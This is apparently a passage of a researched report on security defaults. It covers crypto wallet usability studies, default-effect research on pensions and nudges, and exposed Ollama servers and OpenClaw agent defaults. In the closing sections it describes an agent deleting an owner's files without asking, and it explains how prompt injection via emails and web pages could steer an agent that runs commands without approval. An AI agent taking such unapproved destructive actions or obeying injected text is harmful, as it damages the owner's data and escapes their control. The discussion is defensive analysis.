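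Paper wallets cause a different confusion. A paper wallet is a printed private key, usually in the form of a square barcode that a phone can scan. People know how to look after cash, so they may treat the paper like a banknote, but anyone who sees the key can take the money. In 2013 a Bloomberg television host gave away some bitcoin on air, and a thief took it immediately because the code was visible on screen. The key also keeps working after the money is spent, so someone who throws the paper away throws away the key to anything that later arrives at the same address.

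Confusing vocabulary makes these mistakes more likely. One of Fröhlich, Gutjahr and Alt's interviewees said that a wallet is more like a box for keys than a place for banknotes, and complained that "recovery phrase" does not sound like something private. A newcomer could easily mistake it for a spare password that is reasonable to share with a support agent.

Mai, Pfeffer and colleagues studied how 29 people understood cryptocurrency systems and the threats to them. They found misconceptions that affected people's security and privacy, and concluded that existing wallets and exchanges could not counteract the resulting threats.

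People also rely on protections they know from elsewhere. *I Experienced More than 10 DeFi Scams* (Liu, Huh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 493 US users of decentralised finance (DeFi), trading and lending services that run as programs on a blockchain. Many believed that two-factor authentication, such as a code sent to their phone, would protect them from a "rug pull", in which a project's creators disappear with investors' money. Two-factor authentication can keep strangers out of an account, but it can't stop a project's creators from taking money that users have already given them.

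Joel could make a similar mistake by assuming that his documents can't leave his laptop because his model runs there. The model can't send them anywhere on its own, but he has connected it to an agent that can send messages.

### Approving a request without understanding it

A user who has a perfect backup and understands keys well can still lose everything by signing the wrong thing. This risk is greatest on blockchains such as Ethereum, which run programs called smart contracts as well as recording payments. Many Ethereum currencies are tokens, which means a smart contract records how much each person owns. To use a trading site, the owner signs a token approval, which gives the site's contract permission to move the tokens.

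An approval names a spender and a maximum amount. Suppose Marta has 5,000 dollar-backed tokens and wants to trade 100 of them. If she approves exactly 100, the trading contract takes 100 and its permission is used up. But many sites request an unlimited amount, often by filling in the largest number the field can hold. If Marta signs that, the contract still takes only 100 today, but it keeps permission to take the other 4,900 and any tokens of the same kind that she adds later. The permission lasts until she cancels it, which usually takes another transaction. If thieves wrote the contract, or find a flaw in it that they can exploit, they can take all of these tokens without further approval from her.

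Unlimited requests most likely became common because they are convenient. Each approval is normally a separate transaction, with a fee and a short wait. Twenty trades take forty transactions with exact approvals, but only twenty-one with a single unlimited approval. The site's developer fills in the amount, so anyone who just clicks "confirm" grants unlimited access by default. The user saves a little money and time on every trade, and loses nothing until a thief uses the permission.

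Wallets do little to clarify what users are signing, often displaying requests as raw code or long lists of technical fields (Qin and Duan, 2026, *What I Sign Is Not What I See*). Some requests are even harder to judge because signing them triggers no transaction and carries no fee. Nothing seems to happen when the user signs, but whoever holds the signature can use it later.

Qin and Duan first surveyed 50 people, three-quarters of whom had used wallets for more than a year. When they received a signing request, 78% checked the token amount and 71% checked the recipient's address. Those are good checks for a payment, but how long an approval lasts also matters, and people rarely checked the expiry time. Yet they rated expiry times as fairly easy to understand, much easier than the names of contract functions. Clearer wording alone might therefore not be enough, since people skip things they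 could understand. Most (64%) mainly trusted a familiar wallet screen or a well-known brand.

They then showed 30 people eight simulated requests from MetaMask, a popular Ethereum wallet. The participants decided whether to sign each one and rated its risk from 1 to 5.

| Request | Signed, out of 30 | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on a project's decision | 21 | 2.00 |
| Create a digital collectible | 18 | 2.87 |
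| Log in to a marketplace | 14 | 3.27 |
| Approve a regular amount | 13 | 2.93 |
| Suspicious contract | 13 | 2.90 |
| Approve an unlimited amount | 12 | 4.33 |
| Phishing request | 12 | 3.10 |
| Move tokens to another blockchain | 7 | 3.38 |

People signed the two deceptive requests 42% of the time and the other six 47% of the time, so they were only slightly more cautious about the deceptive ones. More than half refused a routine login, yet 12 signed the phishing request, only one fewer than signed an ordinary approval. Twelve also signed the unlimited approval, even though participants rated it as by far the riskiest request. No real money was at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be with their own wallets.

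Qin and Duan also tested a remedy on 128 people who had used self-custody wallets. Half saw a copy of MetaMask's normal screen. The other half also saw a plain-language explanation of what the signature would allow, with a green, yellow or red risk label. The second group was better at identifying risky requests, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. This is encouraging, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the colours, because someone who ignored the text and refused everything marked red would have scored well. In real use, a wallet will sometimes fail to recognise a malicious contract, and a green label could then do harm.

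Unlimited approvals could have cost ordinary users a lot of money, but it is hard to say how much. Analysts may count a theft that involves a fake website and a hidden approval simply as phishing. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) covers 218 incidents over four years, with total losses of about $7.76 billion. Phishing and social engineering account for $1.51 billion of this, but $1.44 billion of that comes from the 2025 attack on the exchange Bybit, which leaves only about $70 million for the other 11 cases. The average incident cost about $36 million, so the collection is a poor guide to losses of a few thousand dollars. Liu, Huh and colleagues describe phishers who hide approvals inside other transactions, and put all DeFi losses in 2023 at more than $1.95 billion, but that total also includes hacked services and fraudulent projects.

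### Do only beginners fail?

If beginners made nearly all the mistakes, the problem might shrink as people learned. The best comparison comes from Abramova and colleagues, who surveyed 395 cryptocurrency users in North America and Europe in early 2020, about half of them from online communities and half from a commercial panel. They sorted people into three groups by their answers to questions about risk, such as how vulnerable they felt and how well they thought they could protect their keys. "Cypherpunks" were confident enthusiasts who felt safe, "hodlers" were investors who felt capable but worried, and "rookies" doubted their own ability.

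| | Cypherpunks | Hodlers | Rookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 145 | 113 | 137 |
| At least three years' experience | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| Hold more than $100,000 | 15% | 25% | 13% |
| Confidence in explaining public and private keys (1 to 5) | 4.32 | 3.99 | 3.20 |
| Have had a key stolen | Few | Almost 40% | 18% |

Cypherpunks preferred to control their own keys, took care to keep their devices physically secure, and often kept most of their money in hardware wallets, which hold keys offline. Hodlers backed up their wallets and installed anti-malware software, but they relied more on software wallets, which are easier to attack over the internet, and they trusted exchanges more than the other groups did. Rookies followed most security practices less often, and nearly half of them shared control of their keys with someone they trusted or left the keys with a company.

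The hodlers, who had more experience and confidence than the rookies, were about twice as likely to have had a key stolen. But hodlers also had more money to steal, and rookies who kept their coins on an exchange had no key of their own to lose, so the gap doesn't show that skill attracts thieves. The sorting method may also exaggerate the gap, because feeling vulnerable was one of the criteria for being classed as a hodler, and a theft probably makes people feel more vulnerable. Still, the survey suggests that beginners aren't the only ones who fail, and that real expertise helps, since the cypherpunks mostly avoided theft.

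Having more at stake makes people somewhat more careful. Abramova and colleagues estimated that people with more than $10,000 were more likely to keep most of their funds in a hardware wallet. The probability rose from 32% to 46% for cypherpunks, from 21% to 33% for rookies and from 15% to 25% for hodlers. Roberts and Rapp were therefore partly right to expect owners to look after valuable coins, although most people with more than $10,000 still kept most of their funds elsewhere.

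Other studies also find that experienced people make mistakes. *The U in Crypto Stands for Usable* (Voskobojnikov, Wiese and Mehrabi Koushki, 2021) analysed 6,859 reviews about user experience, drawn from 45,821 reviews of the five leading mobile wallets. Both new and experienced users struggled, sometimes in ways that could lead to irreversible losses. People with a complaint are more likely to write a review, so the study can't show how common these problems are. About 23 of the 30 people in Qin and Duan's test had used wallets for more than a year, so at least five of the 12 who signed the phishing request were experienced, even if the other seven people all signed it. The Bybit attack succeeded against a professional exchange whose wallet required more than one signature.

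People do not always learn from being robbed. More than half of the victims in Liu, Huh and colleagues' survey said the incident had not changed how they thought about security. Many moved to another DeFi service to try to win their money back, without changing their habits. Oobit's respondents seem to have learned more from being locked out. This may be because someone who loses a seed phrase knows exactly what they did wrong, while a scam victim can blame the service and pick a different one. DeFi also attracts people willing to gamble, so its users may be unusually slow to become cautious.

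None of these wallet studies went back to the same people later, so they can't show whether individuals improve. Fröhlich, Waltenberger and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain and Cryptocurrency in Human Computer Interaction*, reviewed 99 papers from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that researchers relied mostly on interviews, lab studies and questionnaires. Their review includes one long-running field study, on automated charitable giving. Some of the wallet users who made the worst mistakes lost their coins and gave up, so the experienced owners who remain may look as if they learned more caution than they did. Without a study that follows users for years, we can't tell how much they learned.

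## How often do people change the settings they are given?

A safe setting can protect people who never learn what it does, as long as they don't change it. Most people keep a setting when changing it brings no quick benefit. In a well-known study of pension saving, 61% of new employees kept every part of a default that hardly anyone had picked when they had to choose for themselves. People change defaults more often when they already know what they want or when the default gets in their way, and both are likely among people who install AI agents.

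Economists and psychologists have mostly studied defaults in areas such as pensions, shopping and health, and there is less evidence on privacy and security settings. The review *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information* (2021) found 84 interventions in the papers it could analyse statistically, and only four were defaults. Much of what we know about security defaults comes from the companies that set them.

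### A pension plan before and after

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k) plan, a retirement account with tax advantages. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up, choose a contribution between 1% and 15% of their pay, and divide it among nine funds. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay in a low-risk money market fund. Employees could change the rate or the fund at any time.

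| | Hired in the year before the change | Hired in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan after 3 to 15 months | 37% | 86% |
| Average contribution of those in the plan | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| At 3%, all in the money market fund | About 1% | 61% |

The company dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, which could have explained some of the increase in enrolment. But Madrian and Shea compared two groups of earlier employees, one of which had to wait longer than the other, and found almost the same enrolment in both (48.7% and 49.4%).

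The default changed how much people saved as well as whether they saved. If we count those outside the plan as saving nothing, the average contribution rose from about 2.7% of pay (0.37 × 7.4) to about 3.8% (0.86 × 4.4), even though participants contributed less on average. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, usually a higher one, but stayed at 3% because it was the default. Similarly, if an AI agent shipped with a moderately strict setting, some cautious users might accept it when they would otherwise have chosen something stricter.

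Enrolment rose most among the employees who were least likely to enrol on their own. It went from 13% to 80% in the pay group with the lowest initial rate, and from 68% to 95% in the group with the highest. Lower-paid employees were also more likely to keep the whole default. Among those earning less than $20,000, 74% kept it, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000.

Teaching people about their options helped much less than enrolling them automatically. Madrian and Shea cite studies in which financial education at work raised enrolment by 8 to 12 percentage points, while they expected automatic enrolment to raise it by about 25 points across the whole company. If software is similar, a better default will help Joel more than a better security guide.

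### Why people keep a default

People stay with the default partly because changing it takes effort. An employee who wanted to leave the default had to learn what the funds were and decide how to split the money among them, and the reward was decades away. Madrian and Shea describe a model in which people put off this kind of task indefinitely because they always expect to do it tomorrow.

Suppose that setting up a sandbox would take Joel an hour, and that he loses the equivalent of five minutes each day he goes without one. The sandbox would make up for the hour in 12 days. But if he gives future effort only 80% of the weight of effort today, an hour of work tomorrow feels like 48 minutes. If he waits a day, the total seems to be 48 + 5 = 53 minutes, which is less than 60, so he waits. The next day he makes the same calculation and waits again.

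The pension data fit this explanation fairly well. Among automatically enrolled employees in the plan, the share who kept the whole default fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. Many apparently wanted something else and took a while to arrange it.

People may also read a default as advice. Some of the company's longer-serving employees joined the plan only after the change. The company had not enrolled them automatically, so they had to choose a fund themselves and the default saved them no effort. They were still much more likely to choose the money market fund than colleagues who had joined earlier. Madrian and Shea think these employees took the company's choice for new employees as a recommendation. People who join late may be more cautious investors anyway, but this is good evidence that a default can influence even people it doesn't apply to. Joel could likewise assume that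 an agent's initial settings are the ones its developers consider safe, when the developers may have chosen them to make installation easy.

The third cause is that people measure losses from the default. An employee who leaves the plan gains spending money but loses retirement savings, and one who joins makes the opposite trade. People tend to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, so both have a reason to stay where they are. This may be why Madrian and Shea found higher participation under automatic enrolment than even among employees who had been at the company for many years and could have signed up at any time.

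These causes are often hard to separate. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between car insurance with a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper policy with a limited right. The full right was included in 20% of policies in New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, and 75% in Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default. Drivers in either state could have kept the default to avoid effort, to follow what looked like advice, or to protect what they thought they already had.

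### The dispute over the size of the effect

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it, covering 73,675 people in total. The average effect was d = 0.68, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

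A yes-or-no choice has no natural standard deviation, so the analysis converted percentages using a standard formula, d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups. For the pension study, p₁ is 0.86 and p₂ is 0.37, which gives 2.375 − 1.308, or about 1.07. The effect in the best-known example of defaults is therefore much larger than average. Across all the yes-or-no comparisons, the default shifted choices by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 49 in the pension study.

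Results also varied a lot. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect, and two found an effect in the opposite direction. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and probably smaller for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may have stronger views about the environment.

To find out which of the three causes mattered most, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each cause. Defaults worked better when they looked like advice or like the existing state of affairs, but the effort of opting out made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence against effort as a cause, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Real policies vary a great deal in this respect. Chile, for instance, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box,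 and later required a notarised statement.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice that leave all the options open. Nudges include defaults but also reminders, labels and the order of items on a menu. The average effect was d = 0.43 in the version that critics discuss, or 0.45 in another version of the abstract. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, as defaults do, worked better than those that changed how the options were described.

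Critics objected that researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, so an average of published studies will usually be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several statistical models of this bias and gives more weight to those that predict the data best. The average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

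Neither reply shows that defaults don't work. Maier and colleagues' estimate for structural nudges, which include defaults and other nudges, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the plausible range ran from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect about as well as no average effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues were just as critical of the overall average, but they named defaults as an exception to their warning and cited the 2019 analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

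The 2019 analysis included a check for publication bias, which suggested that studies with *larger* effects were missing. Adding estimates for eight missing studies raised the average to 0.80. This is a little surprising, but Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) suggest in *Meaningless Means #1* that researchers may not bother to run or publish another study showing that defaults work, because everyone in the field already knows it. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about their own check, since such tests are less reliable when results differ as much as these do.

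Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn mainly object to averaging the nudge studies at all. The largest effect in the data, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta and found that customers ate more of it. Averaging that effect with the effect of rearranging a vegetarian menu would not help anyone predict what a new nudge will do. They also point out that Maier and colleagues estimate the effect of financial nudges as zero, with no variation between studies, although those studies include a default in car insurance. It is hard to believe that this default had no effect.

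Later work has not settled the argument. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 earlier meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods. Correcting for bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) defends the nudge studies against the 2022 corrections, which assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the published results are positive, so the models imply that researchers left most of the failures unreported. The same results could arise if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Among positive results alone, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60.

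Field studies of one kind of choice are more useful for understanding defaults. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the research on pensions and found that automatic enrolment raised participation by between 26 and 91 percentage points in the first year. In one of the studies it reviewed, a randomised experiment at an Afghan phone company, 68% of employees enrolled by default were saving after two months, compared with 28% of those who had to sign up. Because employees were assigned at random, earlier differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. It seems safe to conclude that a default can strongly affect what people do in the first few months, but these studies give no reliable way to predict its effect in a new product.

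### Does the effect last?

Early pension studies overstated how much automatic enrolment raises saving over a career. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as earlier research did, suggested that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. Accounting for what happened later reduced the estimate to 0.6%.

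Part of the difference is specific to pensions, because people often cash out their savings when they change jobs. But part of it could apply to any setting. Employees without automatic enrolment gradually signed up or raised their contributions, so the gap between the groups shrank.

Many people also rejected the automatic increases. Earlier research had suggested that about 85% would accept them. At 21 companies, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% did on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. The investment company Vanguard reports that about 60% of its customers still accepted them after three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample may have been more aware of each increase as it approached.

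Defaults may last longer when nothing draws attention to them. A closed network port can stay closed for years without bothering anyone, but an agent that asks permission before each command reminds its user of the setting many times a day.

### Two-factor login

X's *Account Security* page calls two-factor login, such as a password plus a code from a phone, one of the company's strongest protections against hijacking. When X was still called Twitter, it left users to turn this on themselves. Only 2.3% of active accounts had it on in the second half of 2020, according to Twitter figures reported by WeLiveSecurity (2021). Some active accounts are spares or belong to bots, so the share of people who used it was probably higher, but still small.

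In 2021, Google took the opposite approach and began turning on two-step login for people whose accounts already had suitable recovery details, such as a phone number. In February 2022, Google said it had enrolled more than 150 million people this way and that hijackings of their accounts had fallen by half.

That is the best evidence that a security default can protect a very large number of people, but the figure comes from Google and doesn't isolate the effect of the default. It includes about two million YouTube creators whom Google *required* to use two-step login. Google also didn't publish a comparison with similar accounts that it left alone, so some of the fall could have had other causes. Google chose accounts that were ready for the change, so the switch took most of their owners little effort, and few would have been locked out. The policy might have gone worse for people with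 no recovery phone number.

Microsoft has a similar policy for organisations. From late 2019 it gave new business customers a package called security defaults, which includes two-factor login. Microsoft said in 2022 that organisations using the package suffered 80% fewer account compromises than its customers as a whole. This is also the company's own figure, and the organisations compared may differ in other ways. For example, a small company that has just opened its first Microsoft account may have fewer old accounts and passwords for attackers to exploit.

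Comparing Twitter's 2.3% with Google's 150 million shows that the companies could reach users who would not have looked for the setting. The comparison does not measure the size of the default effect, because the first figure is a share of accounts and the second is a count of people. Marta would also benefit if her email provider turned on two-factor login for her, but this would not protect the seed phrase in her drawer.

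### Teenagers' accounts and parental controls

In September 2024, Instagram started putting teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and restrict who can message them and what they see. Meta, Instagram's owner, said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept these restrictions.

The 97% figure is higher than any in the pension studies, but inertia is only part of the reason. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so a teenager who wants to change them may be refused or not dare to ask. The figure also counts only users whom Instagram recognises as teenagers, which leaves out those who gave a false birth date and received an adult account without the default. It is therefore better evidence about defaults that users need permission to change than about defaults in general. Joel is the administrator of his laptop, so nobody can impose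 the same kind of restriction there.

Uptake is far lower when parents have to set up the protection. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. Parental supervision and Teen Accounts protect against somewhat different things, but the gap in uptake is still large. A parent who wants supervision has to know that it exists, find it and get the teenager to agree. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025 present the same obstacle, because they also require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts.

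Some parents who don't use the controls may trust their children or prefer to talk to them, while others have never heard of the feature. Low uptake therefore doesn't necessarily mean that parents considered the controls and decided against them. This matters for AI settings too, because a better default can help people who don't know about a risk but will annoy those who have thought about it and accept it.

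### When defaults fail

Beshears and colleagues studied a default that most people rejected. A British company enrolled new employees to save 12% of their pay, whereas previous research had looked at defaults of 1% to 6%. The company added nothing to the first 12% an employee saved, but matched the next 6% pound for pound. Most people would therefore have done better to save less than 12% and spend the difference, or to save more and receive the match.

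After a year, only 25% of employees were still at the 12% default. In earlier studies with a 3% default, between 33% and 71% had stayed at it after roughly the same time. Beshears and colleagues had no comparison group at the same company with a lower default, so they could not measure exactly how much of the difference was due to the higher rate. But the likely reason is that people notice losing 12% of every pay cheque and have a good idea of what they would rather do with the money.

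About 66% of the same employees kept the default investments for the whole year, even though most of those who did had changed their contribution rate. They changed the setting they had an opinion about and left the one they found confusing, so they were not unusually active or well informed about their pensions in general.

The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) also finds that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that defaults had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work showing that defaults also lose influence when people distrust whoever set them. Someone who installs a local model because they dislike how AI companies restrict their chatbots may distrust a strict default for the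 same reason.

Some people are more likely than others to stay with a bad default. The employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than Beshears and colleagues would have predicted from the other employees' choices. The evidence suggests that this was not because 12% suited them better. Among employees who left the default, those with low incomes chose rates further from 12% than those with high incomes. If low earners generally wanted a rate further from the default, they had more reason to leave it, yet they were more likely to stay. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low earners found it harder to make an active choice, for example because they knew less about finance or were more likely to procrastinate.

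Users of AI agents could divide in a similar way. If the default sandbox hides the folder that Joel wants his agent to work on, he has a strong reason to change the setting on the first day. A skilled user might open only that folder. A less skilled one might turn the sandbox off, because that is easier to work out. Someone with even less confidence might give up on the task. The default would have failed the first two users, but the second would be left much less safe.

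The pension results also suggest which settings Joel will leave alone. He changed Ollama's network address because the default stopped his phone from connecting. Many owners of exposed AI servers may have done the same. The missing password caused him no trouble, so he had no reason to think about it.

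## What safety settings does local AI ship with, and what do users do with them?

Some people opened Ollama to the network as Joel did, but on machines with public addresses, so anyone who scans the internet can find their servers. Published counts of these servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000.

Nobody knows how many people run Ollama, so we can't tell from the counts what share of users expose a model. The counts are more useful for working out how a local model ends up with loose settings. Sometimes the maker shipped it that way, sometimes the user loosened a safe setting to get something working, and sometimes the user wanted the safeguard gone. Joel's agent, OpenClaw, ships with settings that keep strangers out, but since April 2026 its default settings have also let it run commands on its owner's computer without asking.

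### Is Ollama open by default?

Whether Ollama is open to other machines by default depends on how the user installs it. *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, confirms that an ordinary install uses loopback, which accepts connections only from the same machine. Reports that call Ollama open by default are therefore wrong about Joel's laptop. LM Studio, another program for running models at home, also uses loopback, judging by the addresses listed in OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*.

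A container runs a program with its own files and network, apart from the rest of the machine. Inside a container, the loopback address leads only to the container itself, so a program that listens only there can't receive anything from outside, even from the computer it runs on. The build file for Ollama's official container image in 2025 therefore set the program to listen on every address. The person who starts the container then "publishes" a port to make the program reachable, and the usual command publishes it on all of the computer's addresses.

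OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that Docker, a common program for running containers, sends traffic for published ports through its own forwarding rules, so a firewall's ordinary rules for incoming traffic may not block it. Someone can follow the container instructions, change no settings and end up with an open server.

How exposed the model is also depends on the machine's network. A home router normally blocks connections from outside the house, so Joel's change mostly exposes his model to other devices on his Wi-Fi. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall, the same change exposes the model to the whole internet.

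Neither version of Ollama requires a password. Requests for a login date back to October 2023, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* by LeakIX, a service that searches for exposed servers. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a login. Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested a proxy, a separate program that checks a password before passing requests on to Ollama. He later said he did so because people want many different kinds of login, which existing proxies already provide.

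LeakIX replies that most users only want to reach their model from another machine and will never set up a proxy. This is believable, but LeakIX goes too far when it claims that nobody does, because its count would not include a server behind a properly configured proxy.

LeakIX also points to databases whose makers once relied on users to add a login. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB's makers later changed the defaults. Redis, another database, had added a mode in 2016 that refuses outside connections until the owner configures them. Both databases originally listened on every address, as Ollama's container does, so the comparison fits the container better than Ollama's ordinary install.

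### Why the counts differ so much

In the largest and longest count, SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys scanned for 293 days and recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and produced most of the activity.

The total is much higher than the number of servers open at any one time. Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so a scanner may count one machine several times. The scan produced 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each open server roughly once a day, about that many were open at a time. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a reasonably close one-day count of 21,100.

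Censys then cut its figure in half, to about 10,600, by removing every host with more than 45 services. More than half of the original hosts were on one Amazon network, and over 70% of those offered at least 49 services each, while no host at the next-largest provider offered more than 26. An ordinary owner has little reason to run so many services on one machine, so Censys concluded that many of the hosts were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. SentinelLABS reports no similar correction, so its total may also include decoys.

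Cisco, the networking company, found only 1,139 servers because it searched an existing index, Shodan, for Ollama on its standard port. Censys found more than a quarter of its servers on other ports. Cisco acknowledges that its method misses these and any that Shodan hasn't indexed. It also treated the name of a Python web server, Uvicorn, as a sign of Ollama. Ollama isn't written in Python, so a few of the servers Cisco counted may have been running something else.

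| Count | Open servers | How the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Every host seen over 293 days |
| SentinelLABS, persistent hosts | About 23,000 | Hosts seen more than 100 times |
| Censys | 21,100 | One day, all ports |
| Censys, corrected | 10,600 | The same day, without likely decoys |
| LeakIX | 12,269 | Servers without a login, from a continuous scan |
| Cisco | 1,139 | Search of an existing index, standard port |

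The corrected Censys figure and LeakIX's figure are the best estimates of how many servers are open on a given day. A range of 10,000 to 25,000 is safer, because the researchers counted at different times and only Censys describes removing decoys.

Most of these servers did not answer test questions. Cisco sent each one a simple question, and 214 (about 19%) answered. Censys asked two questions and got at least one answer from about 15%. The rest may have had no model ready or may have been too slow. Their owners had still left them reachable without a password, so a server that did not answer during the test could answer a stranger later.

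### Who runs the open servers?

LeakIX argues that the exposed servers are mostly cloud deployments, not hobbyists' machines. Its data only partly support this, because the four networks it names as the largest account for about 4,100 of the 12,269 servers, or a third. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. When it grouped the same hosts more broadly, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and another 32% on the largest cloud platforms. Joel's situation is therefore common among exposed servers, but it may not be typical.

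Some users may not have chosen their settings. Censys noticed clusters of servers at two companies that provide technology to other businesses, and suspects that the companies set them up for customers. It also found that many hosting companies publish tutorials on running Ollama. If a tutorial tells readers to open the port, thousands can make the same mistake without thinking about network addresses.

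More than 48% of the hosts SentinelLABS found were labelled as able to use tools. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that they were connected to other software, but the label shows only that a model can write a request to use a tool, such as a request to read a file. Another program has to carry out the request, and the label doesn't show whether one is installed. The figure is therefore the share of servers on which an open port could allow something more serious than free use of a model.

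The number of open servers also can't be turned into a failure rate, because the total number of Ollama users is unknown. If we assume hypothetical totals of two million and 20 million users, 23,000 persistent servers would be about 1.2% of the first and about 0.1% of the second. Ollama has had millions of downloads, but one person may download it several times and another may never open it. Scanners can't detect most private installs because those installs are still on loopback.

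### OpenClaw keeps strangers out but trusts the agent

OpenClaw describes its defaults as conservative, which is fair for outside access. On an ordinary install, its gateway (the part that receives messages and controls the agent) listens only on loopback. In a container it listens on every address, but it won't start that way unless a login is configured. Setup creates a long random password even for a gateway on loopback. The gateway also rejects blank passwords and the sample passwords from published examples, so people can't run a copied configuration without replacing them.

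Because of these checks, an OpenClaw gateway that turns up in a scan will probably require a password, whereas anyone can usually use an Ollama server found the same way. A count of reachable gateways would therefore be a poor estimate of how many agents a stranger could control, unless the researchers also tested whether each gateway let them in.

The defaults are much looser once a message has reached the agent. In late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed full permission with no prompts as the default for commands on the owner's computer. OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* lists the sandbox as off by default. If Joel asks the agent to tidy his downloads folder, it can delete his tax documents without asking him.

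In May 2026, OpenClaw called running commands without approval prompts "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". Its *Security trust model* still used that wording in September. The argument is that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted person. On this view, the login and pairing code keep other people out, so whoever gives the agent an instruction is entitled to have it carried out. A prompt would only ask the user to confirm what they had just requested. Someone who sends the agent a job from a phone may also not be around to answer.

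Prompt injection weakens this argument, because strangers wrote most of the emails and web pages that the agent reads for Joel. OpenClaw's developers advise owners to restrict who may talk to the agent, and also to assume that others can manipulate the model and limit the damage it could then do. The default follows the first part of this advice much better than the second, because an agent that runs commands without approval prompts or a sandbox has few limits on the damage it could do.

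The one-person assumption also fails easily at home. If Joel lets his sister message the agent, she can use every tool he has given it, because everyone who can message an agent shares its permissions. If he instead sets up a separate agent for her on the same gateway, each agent can by default read the other's conversations, unless it runs in a sandbox. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust one another, but Joel and his sister may trust each other and not expect to share their messages.

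In May, OpenClaw advised users to start with the smallest access that still works and widen it later. The "hardened baseline" on the same page blocked commands entirely, but a default installation gave them full permission. The audit command warns about this setting, though OpenClaw says the warning isn't proof of a problem because it chose full permission as the default.

Joel could switch to a preset called "cautious", which allows only commands on a list and prompts him about the rest. Switching takes one command, but he has to stop the gateway first. Turning on the sandbox is a bigger step. By default, sandboxed commands can't access the network or the agent's usual working folder. He might well turn the sandbox off again the first time a command can't download a file.

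### How OpenClaw's defaults changed in 2026

The project began the year as Clawdbot, became Moltbot on January 27, and became OpenClaw two days later, according to the security company Tenable. Its defaults also changed, but not all in the same direction.

| Setting | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Address on an ordinary install | Loopback | Loopback |
| Address in a container | Loopback | Every address |
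| Gateway login | Optional at first, though the setup wizard created one | Required |
| Commands on the owner's devices | Blocked by default on linked Macs; uncertain elsewhere | Run without a prompt |
| Sandbox | Optional | Off |

In January, OpenClaw warned that its gateway enforced a login only if the owner had set one. The setup wizard created one, but if an owner skipped the wizard, any program on the same computer could connect and change the agent's settings. OpenClaw fixed this by making the gateway refuse connections until it had a login. The change protects people who never learn that the setting exists, and it requires almost no effort from them because the wizard creates the login.

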